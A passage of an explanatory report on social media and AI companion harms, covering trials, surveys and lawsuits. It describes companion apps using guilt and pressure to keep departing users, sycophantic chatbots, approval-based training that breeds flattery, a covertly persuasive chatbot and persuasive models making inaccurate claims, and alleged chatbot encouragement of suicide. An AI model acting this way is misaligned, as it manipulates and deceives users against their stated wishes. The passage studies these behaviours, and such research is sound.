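|---|---|---|
| Share who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on heavy days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Use prevented on very late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

Lauren Hale, one of the researchers, calls these figures an upper limit. They would be lower if teenagers switched apps or found a way around the rules.

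Meta will pay roughly $5 billion of the total only if its rivals accept similar restrictions and make matching payments. It would then tighten its rules to one hour a day per app and a nine-hour block at night, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, which compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company loses users if it restricts them alone, so Meta now has an interest in binding its competitors to the same limits, as did the refiners who had already invested in unleaded gasoline.

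Scientific American quotes the view that TikTok and YouTube have "every incentive" to join, because the states could sue them next. AEI, an American think tank, thinks they may not, and TikTok's first move supports that doubt. A month after Meta settled, TikTok reached its own agreement with Alabama, with commitments that Keller considers weak compared with Meta's. Alabama receives $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok, so Alabama has a reason to recommend the weaker terms to them.

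Other critics doubt that the settlement would change much even if everyone joined. Jennifer King of Stanford University, interviewed for *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), points out that the settlement leaves infinite scroll in place. Meetali Jain, who runs a legal advocacy group, objects that it relies on parents to police their children instead of changing the algorithms that keep children from leaving. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, but the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents may never see the results.

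### The dispute over harm to adolescents

The evidence that social media harms adolescents goes beyond the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. The harm found in the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges is hard to explain by unhappy students choosing to use Facebook more, because students didn't choose when their college got it. Research on sleep also suggests harm. Hale and her colleagues compared the same young people on different nights and found that when they used their phones more than their own average, they fell asleep over an hour later and slept over 20 minutes less. Hale describes an "overwhelming, widespread consensus" on harm to sleep, though teenagers may also use their phones because they can't sleep.

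Sceptics reply that a harm large enough to explain a national rise in depression should be visible in comparisons of heavy and light users. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Even that small association could arise partly because unhappy teenagers go online more. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. If the sceptics are right, restrictions could cut isolated teenagers off from friends and distract adults from the real causes of teenagers' distress.

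The trap suggests one reason such comparisons could miss a large harm. In a hypothetical school, every pupil's well-being is 8 out of 10 before Instagram arrives. Afterwards users fall to 6.9, and the few who stay off it fall to 7 because they miss out on plans. A survey would show a difference of only 0.1 between the groups, although Instagram had lowered users' well-being by 1.1. But the results would be the same if something unrelated to Instagram had made the whole school unhappier, so the possibility that surveys miss a large harm is not evidence that one exists.

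Researchers could settle this by removing a platform from some whole schools or towns but not others. Australia's law might have served as a rough test, but so far most children have stayed online.

Restrictions on children's use have come before scientific agreement on the harm. The non-smokers' campaign of the 1970s also came before such agreement, and it began with annoyance. Parents likewise don't need a study to object to a child who won't look up from a phone at dinner. Acting early can save decades if the harm is real, but it can also fail, as the early American bans on cigarettes did.

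### Children and adults

Almost every change so far applies to minors. Australia's law covers children under 16, Meta's new limits cover users under 18, and school phone rules cover pupils. The students in the experiments on the trap were all 18 or older, so none of these age limits would help them.

A norm is easier to form around children's use because the defence of personal choice, which served tobacco companies well, is weak when the user is 13. Parents and teachers already have the authority to say no, and adults can support limits for children without giving up anything themselves. Companies also lose less revenue from a rule for teenagers than from one for everyone.

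Adults would have to apply a norm against adult use to themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues think broad limits on adults are unlikely and perhaps unwise, since many adults value the platforms for news and entertainment and may worry less about missing out. They prefer warning labels, moderate taxes or rules against designs that punish people for staying away, such as hiding comments from anyone without an account. In the United States, constitutional protection of free speech makes even some restrictions for teenagers hard to pass into law, which Keller gives as one reason states have turned to settlements.

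## Trials and usage studies of AI companions and persuasive AI

Much of the dispute over social media rests on surveys of people who had already chosen how much to use it, whereas researchers studying AI chatbots turned early to randomised trials. So far they have found small average effects on loneliness and relationships, and large effects on political opinions when people argue with a chatbot. The trials are too small to measure effects on suicide and delusion, the most serious harms people have linked to chatbots.

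Knox and colleagues call an AI companion harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Most trials test only one of these comparisons. Evidence that a flattering chatbot does more harm than a neutral one would support a norm against designing chatbots to flatter, while evidence that people do better without a chatbot would support a norm against using one.

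### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

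The expressive voice kept people using the chatbot longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Among people who used it for equally long, those with either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those with text (regression coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11). This comparison leaves out any harm a voice does by keeping people on the chatbot longer.

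People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so this part of the study wasn't randomised. Someone having a lonely month might talk to ChatGPT more. Overall, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

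### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants, about half of them for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That would move someone from the middle of the group past about 4% of the others. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person, without working noticeably less, but their mood didn't improve.

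Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe. If they are right, a norm against AI companionship would not reduce this effect.

The random assignment makes the result look more reliable than it is. Participants knew which group they were in. Also, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although adjusting for dropout gave similar estimates. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people most attached to it may not have joined.

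### Relief from loneliness

Other experiments have found that AI companions make people less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes work in which a companion gave temporary relief, right after a conversation and over a week, because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students with a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one.

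A person can still relieve loneliness better than a chatbot. In another study, people texted either a chatbot or a randomly chosen peer every day, and those who texted a peer became less lonely. Each pair of peers had met briefly in person first, which may have helped.

These findings don't contradict those of Zhao and colleagues. A chatbot can be better company than YouTube in the evening and still replace a phone call the next day. Relief after a conversation also doesn't show that someone will be less lonely in a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being, but unhappy people may also be more likely to keep using a companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes similarly mixed research. Users reported emotional support, but a comparison over time found more negative psychological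 expression among them.

### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a warmer chatbot makes people more attached. They altered an AI model's internal activations to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and seemed to care about the user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

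| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot seemed in the first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging it seemed in the twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference |

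People found the warm versions less appealing over time but grew sadder about losing them. About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, a combination that also occurs in addiction. Kirk and colleagues estimate that if 100 people discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one, about 9 more of them would develop this pattern. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, though, and sadness rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot.

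Talking to the AI about personal matters left people's emotional health very slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations) than talking to it about politics. A separate group who talked to the AI only once fared about the same as those who discussed personal matters for a month, so the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

The moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, because people found the warmest one off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was approaching the level of warmth that made people most attached.

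### What happens after a goodbye

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues sent 200 farewells to each of six popular companion apps after a short chat. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sent none.

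GPT-4o wrote the user's side of these chats, so the figures show how the apps respond to a simulated user in a brief exchange. Real users would get such replies less often, since people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations in three collections of real chats.

The team then tested the replies on 1,161 adults who had just chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain goodbye from the chatbot, 98 seconds after it hinted that it had one more thing to say, and 42 to 63 seconds after the other tactics. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

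An extra minute does little harm, and the experiment doesn't show the effect of hundreds of them, but it does show that the tactics work against what people say they want. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, which a company would miss if it measured only the next few minutes.

### Flattery and judgment

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

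Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who got the comparison chatbot. This also affects the other person in the quarrel, so it is some evidence of harm to others. But the comparison chatbot was told to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable. The experiment therefore measures the difference between agreement and disagreement, which is probably larger than the difference between flattery and an even-handed answer.

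In the longest study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent as much time with other people. By the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family.

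A fifth of a point is a small difference, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Sycophancy made no clear difference to three of the study's four main outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how highly they rated themselves. It didn't affect their emotional well-being either.

### How training on approval produces flattery and clinging

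A company can end up with a sycophantic chatbot without anyone wanting one. After a model has learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing, the company adjusts it using people's reactions:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
2. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices.
3. It adjusts the chatbot so that replies with high predicted scores become more likely.
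4. It gathers new reactions, perhaps from customers who press a thumbs-up button, and repeats the process.

People seem to like flattery more than candour, and if they do, each round of optimizing a chatbot for user preferences makes it a little more flattering. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them.

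Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a flattering reply and a plain one are otherwise equally good, and *q* is the share of people who prefer the flattering one. In a standard simplified model of this training,

odds of flattery afterwards = odds of flattery before × (*q* / (1 − *q*))^*k*,

where *k* is larger the harder the company trains. If 55% prefer flattery and *k* is 10, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A chatbot that used to flatter in 10% of its replies would now do so in 45%. If people were evenly split, nothing would change.

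Rewarding long sessions or return visits can produce clinging in a similar way. A reply that delays the user's exit lengthens the session, so it gets more reward than a polite farewell, and training makes such replies more common. Rewarding return visits also favors whatever makes people want a chatbot, even if they like it less. Approval ratings can also mislead if the company collects them early. A company that collected ratings of Kirk and colleagues' chatbots after one session would have seen the warm ones lead by nearly three times as much as they did after a month.

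This could explain the clinging replies, but the audit of companion apps can't show that it does. A model may have learned to plead from romantic fiction, or a company may have written an instruction that encourages pleading. Knox and colleagues list engagement targets, training data and commercial incentives as possible causes, but present these links as hypotheses to test. Flourish gave no clinging replies, which at least shows that a companion app can work without them.

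### What makes AI persuasive

Persuasion researchers have selected AI replies for their effect on people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. With GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the shift remained a month later.

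The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points | Accuracy of the AI's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in initial training | 1.6 | Higher, if later training was the same |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 | Share of accurate claims down 12.5 points |
| Reward model picks each reply of an open model | 2.3 | Down 2.2 points |
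| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Down from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o |

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points. How a model is trained after its initial training mattered more than a tenfold increase in size. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds, then used it to select the best of at least 12 candidates for each turn. This made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so persuasive AI isn't limited to the companies with the biggest models.

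The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. With the most persuasive combination of methods, 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of producing so many claims. As with flattery, selecting replies for their effect on people unintentionally made the model worse.

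Two later studies extended these results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports sizable effects on signing real petitions and giving money to charity, in experiments with 14,779 people. In all this work, participants had agreed to talk with an AI that would try to change their minds or behaviour, or at least to discuss the subject the AI had been given.

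### Persuasion in ordinary use

People seldom discuss politics with a chatbot unless someone asks them to. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four normal weeks, some participants got a different version for eight weeks. It quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation gave it the chance.

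| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (could be chance) | 21 |

The covert version had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people assigned to this version never saw the subject mentioned. The rarity of these mentions doesn't fully explain the small effect, because people whose earlier chats had offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with few openings but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

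Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though the differences were only about 0.12 standard deviations. A norm against manipulation depends on people being able to recognise it, and some of these users did.

The experiment probably understates what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept those instructions restrained, and told participants they might encounter persuasive information. But they picked an issue on which few people have firm views, so the effect might have been even smaller in an election. A shift of one percentage point can still decide a close election. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly also use AI to text voters directly. They can do this without waiting for a voter to raise the subject, but the voter can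 ignore the message.

### Suicide, delusion and other rare harms

The average effect can be near zero even when a few people are seriously harmed. Families have blamed chatbots for suicides, sometimes in lawsuits, and journalists have described users whose delusions a chatbot encouraged.

A trial of ordinary size would almost certainly miss such cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot causes one psychotic episode a month for every 100,000 users. A month-long trial with 1,000 people would have a 1% chance of including one, yet among 100 million users it would cause 1,000 episodes a month. If a trial with *n* participants records no cases, statisticians can rule out only rates above about 3/*n*, or one in 327 for a trial of 981 people.

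Trials also differ from the situations in which severe harm might occur. Using a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day is very different from talking to one all night, and a month may be too short for a delusion to develop. Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants throughout, as researchers have a duty to protect them, but this makes a crisis less likely than it would be for someone alone at home.

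Individual cases can't settle the question either. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have taken their own lives even without a chatbot, and being in crisis may itself lead people to use one. A case-control study like Doll and Hill's would be more informative. Researchers could compare the earlier chatbot use of people in hospital after a first psychotic episode with that of similar patients admitted for other reasons. They would need dated records to tell whether heavy use came before or after the illness began, and the chatbot companies hold the most complete ones.

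### Who is most affected

The use of AI companions is easier to measure than the harm they cause. A third of the British adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to use it in these ways. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

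The evidence is inconsistent on who is most vulnerable. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people prone to strong emotional attachments tended to end up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises other research finding that heavy, emotionally dependent use worsens loneliness, particularly for people with little human support. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people with weak social ties no more than others, and Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that clearly changed its effect. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to stop using AI, those who had held accounts longest benefited most, and daily hours of use made no difference.

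These results could all be right if almost anyone enjoys flattery but only people with few alternatives come to depend on it. Campaigners' description of the problem as one for vulnerable people would then fit dependence but not flattery.

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found changes by the AI companies, such as new models and safety limits, more disruptive to their relationships than public opinion or the views of friends. They had volunteered to discuss relationships that mattered to them, so their accounts can't show how often such relationships go wrong. The accounts do suggest that outside disapproval has little influence on committed users, and that companies can hurt the people they mean to protect by suddenly making a companion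 colder.

There is especially little evidence about children. Kirk, Ibrahim, Hackenburg and their colleagues all tested adults, so their results may not apply to a 13-year-old who is still learning how friendships work.

### Comparison with smoking research in 1950 and 1964

| | Smoking, 1950 | Smoking, 1964 | AI companions, 2026 | Persuasive AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest method | Case-control studies | Studies that followed large groups for years | Randomised trials of two to four weeks | Randomised trials of up to eight weeks |
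| Main outcome | Lung cancer | Death from lung cancer | Loneliness, attachment and satisfaction | Political opinions |
| Size of effect | Odds of being a smoker about 14 times as high among men with lung cancer (London) | Risk about 9 to 10 times as high for the average smoker, and at least 20 times for heavy smokers | Mostly 0.2 standard deviations or less | 0.034 standard deviations covertly, 0.36 openly |

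Researchers have better methods for studying the harms of AI than they had for tobacco. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so the tobacco industry could always object that the evidence was only statistical. A company can't make that objection to a trial that randomly assigns people to use a flattering chatbot.

But the trials measure much milder outcomes. A four-week trial in 1950 that randomly assigned 981 people to smoke or not might have shown some coughing, a growing desire to smoke and perhaps a better mood, but it would not have shown cancer. The AI trials likewise can't rule out a serious harm that takes years to develop. For suicide and delusion, the case reports and lawsuits described here are weaker evidence than doctors had about lung cancer in 1950, because those doctors could compare hundreds of patients with hundreds of people who didn't have the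 disease.

The evidence is even further from what Terry's committee had in 1964, when many studies pointed the same way. Trials of AI companions have produced conflicting results even on whether companions make people more or less lonely, depending on what the researchers compare them with. A careful committee today could conclude that flattery attracts users, that some chatbots discourage users from leaving, and that AI can change political opinions in a single conversation. It could not conclude that companions damage most people's health.

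AI products also change faster than researchers can study them. Cigarettes changed little enough that a study begun in 1951 was still useful in 1964. Ibrahim and colleagues began their experiments with GPT-4o in January 2026, five months after OpenAI released GPT-5. A company can therefore respond to almost any finding by saying that it applies only to an old model, and sometimes that will be true.

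## Signs of a norm in surveys, courts, laws and product changes

Parents, attorneys general and legislators have acted without waiting for longer trials. By late 2026 at least ten American states had sued chatbot companies, New York and California had laws on AI companions, and two leading companies had withdrawn a model or closed a service to children. We would expect all of this if a norm were forming, but each can also happen without one. Congress banned alcohol while many people went on drinking, and a company may drop a product because few customers want it.

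### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for companionship or emotional support run from 4% to 35%, depending on the question. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. The Next Web reports that Pew's figure for companionship was 4%. In YouGov's April survey, *AI Usage* (2026), 14% said they had talked to an AI for companionship. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports 27%, but its definition includes people who chat with an AI for amusement or advice. The highest figure comes from Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), in which 35% had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users.

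Oddly, more people have tried a companion app than have ever talked to an AI for companionship. Some probably tried one out of curiosity, and others may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app. Estimates of romantic use vary just as much. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University found that 15% of young adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly used chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. Gizmodo cites a survey of 2,000 adults under 40 in which only 1% said they had an AI companion.

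Survey results for children also depend on the question. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that about half of teenagers aged 13 to 17 used companions regularly. But *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that only 12% of teenagers had got emotional support from a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI. Of those users, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all children that age.

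AI companions have reached mass use among American teenagers by the broadest of these definitions, though still only a minority of adults use them by the narrowest. A norm could therefore form while the practice is still uncommon, as the early campaigners against cigarettes hoped.

### What adults think of it

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for loneliness (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

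| Age | More to hurt | More to help | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% |
| All adults | 39% | 19% | 27% |

People who saw harm outnumbered those who saw help by two to one but were not a majority. Asian Americans were the only ethnic group in which more people saw help (37%) than harm (25%).

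The youngest adults are the most pessimistic, although they are also the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), one in five adults under 30 got emotional support from chatbots. Some of these users may regret it, like the students who wished Instagram didn't exist. But the other four in five don't use chatbots for support, so most of the pessimists could be non-users judging their friends' use.

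People can believe that something is harmful without disapproving of it. About as many Americans blamed smoking for lung cancer in 1954, almost two decades before smoking began its steady decline.

In a February 2026 poll for ARI, an advocacy group, 61% of more than 2,000 registered voters called it unacceptable for technology companies to offer chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships. The question is useful because it directly measures disapproval of what companies do rather than what users do. But it covers only romantic and erotic chatbots, and a voter who dislikes erotic chatbots may not object to a study assistant that flatters students to keep them talking.

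Some people also see a victim other than the user. Gizmodo reports a study by the Kinsey Institute, which researches sexuality, in which 61% of adults considered it cheating to sext with a chatbot or form a romantic connection with one. If that view spreads, harm to partners could help build a norm against such use, as harm to non-smokers did with tobacco. The norm would again apply to users, and it would affect the company only if customers left.

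Views differ outside the United States. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* describes a YouGov survey of 9,912 people in which Western respondents mostly saw artificial intimacy as a threat to human closeness, while Asian respondents seemed readier to accept it. CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* describes international surveys in which nearly one in five people found a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. Agreement on how AI affects personal relationships ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America. The gap is very large, though with about 1,000 respondents across 70 countries, the regional figures must be based on few people.

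### Stronger disapproval for children

Most parents already object to AI as a companion for children. Pew Research Center found that only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. It was the only use Pew asked about that a majority rejected. About eight in ten were comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot to look things up. In a June 2026 YouGov survey, 69% of parents said they would definitely not let an AI be their child's main friend or companion. ARI found that 82% of voters would bar under-16s from romantic or erotic chatbots.

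The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research group, found the same contrast in attitudes toward young and old users. More than 70% of respondents wanted parents and schools to discourage children from bonding emotionally with AI. When asked about a lonely older person, only 12.6% thought the risks generally outweighed the benefits, and nearly a third said it depended on the individual. People evidently object to AI companionship for users they think can't judge the risk or are still learning how to get on with other people, rather than to AI companionship in general.

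This disapproval hasn't stopped children from talking to AI about their feelings, and many parents may not have expressed it. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Of the children who had seen a chatbot produce something unsuitable for their age, only a third had told a trusted adult. A parent who disapproves but never says so is like the silent dinner guest in the threshold model.

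### The stigma users feel

Verasight surveyed 1,000 adults in May 2026 about people who use AI as a therapist or mentor (*A third of Americans view AI-as-therapist users negatively*, 2026). 35% viewed them negatively, 10% positively and 55% neither way. Only 15% were extremely negative. The negative share would presumably be higher for people who have AI romantic partners, because using AI as a mentor sounds more respectable.

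Interviews show how users experience this disapproval. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) watched videos mocking people like her, read comments saying nobody loved them, and began to doubt what she was doing. Another participant thought the worst part was "that you can't tell anyone". In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a therapist recalled a support group calling them "double-crazy", and another participant resented the assumption that they needed rescuing.

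Users can escape some of the stigma by finding each other. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes people with AI partners who became friends on the Chinese social network rednote and cared less about what others thought. In Bicchieri's terms, they had gained a new reference network. But such groups have their own disputes. Lee and colleagues found that Reddit users who wanted to discuss whether their companion was more than a machine often received insults about their mental health.

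Stigma makes using AI for therapy look rarer than it is. In YouGov's April survey, 6% of adults had used AI for therapy, yet only 7% said they knew anyone who had. If users were spread evenly, a person with 50 acquaintances would know roughly three users. Some users may never mention it, but others are hiding it. In the June survey, 9% of Americans and 18% of adults under 30 had hidden how much they used AI from a partner or relative. The June figures cover every kind of use, including homework and office work.

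People can easily condemn a practice that seems rare, but they will find it hard to object in person because those who do it keep quiet about it.

### What others are thought to approve of

All these polls record people's own opinions, not what they think their friends or most Americans approve of, so they can't establish whether an injunctive norm exists. If 61% of voters privately reject romantic chatbots but assume that most others accept them, a campaign that published the true figure could work as quickly as the trial in Riyadh. If voters already know that most people agree with them, publishing the figure would change little. Pollsters could find out which is the case by also asking, "What share of people do you think find this unacceptable?"

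Repeated use may be pushing opinion the other way. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Before and after, the participants rated how acceptable it is for people in general to turn to chatbots in various ways.

| Use of a chatbot | Average rise in acceptability, in scale points |
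|---|---|
| Seeking advice | 0.17 |
| Seeking care | 0.45 |
| Seeking friendship | 0.47 |
| Sharing intimate information | 0.74 |

These increases are far too large to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. People may have changed their answers because they had thought about the subject for a week, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Those who agreed to take part also presumably had no strong objection to chatbots. Still, if a few conversations make people more tolerant of AI friendship, there will be fewer potential objectors as use spreads. Campaigners against cigarettes faced the same difficulty once most people had a smoker in the family.

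### AI that recommends how to vote

Americans disapprove more clearly of political advice from AI than of AI companionship. In YouGov's January survey, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 73% thought publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how to vote, and 11% thought they should. In April the figures were 73% and 8%. Most Democrats (74%) and Republicans (78%) were opposed, as were 64% of adults under 45 and about 80% of older people.

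In January, 40% of respondents would have allowed AI to advise on investments and 35% would not, so they weren't simply rejecting every kind of AI advice. But the voting question describes only a tool that openly recommends a candidate. People could react differently to a campaign that uses AI to argue with voters, or to a chatbot that slips arguments into other conversations.

Commercial persuasion is harder to judge, because people often ask for it. In April, 30% of respondents said they had used AI for product recommendations. None of these polls included a question about chatbots that steer users towards a sponsor's products without telling them.

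Some people already do what most say should not be allowed. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 11% of companion users had explored whom or what to vote for with their chatbot. Exploring a choice is different from being told what to do, but the two may be hard to keep separate in a long conversation.

### Families' lawsuits

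In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. It was the first wrongful-death suit against the company. She alleged that its app had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot, and that the company had designed the app to make children dependent.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim. The decision was therefore important for other families, but the judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

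Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and given him information about suicide methods. They also blamed the company for releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, after too little safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

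In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. A settlement can bring a family money and spare it a trial, but no jury then decides what happened. The public would learn more from a verdict or a published archive of company documents.

By June, the number of lawsuits against OpenAI had grown to more than 20, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Stan also reports that courts have refused to give chatbot companies the protection that websites have for what their users post. That makes AI cases easier to bring than cases over social media posts, because the company's own product generated the disputed words.

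### The states join in

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, apparently the first suit by a US state against a companion-chatbot company. On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September.

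On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers had helped prepare. The eight suits are therefore weaker evidence of widespread disapproval than eight independent decisions would be.

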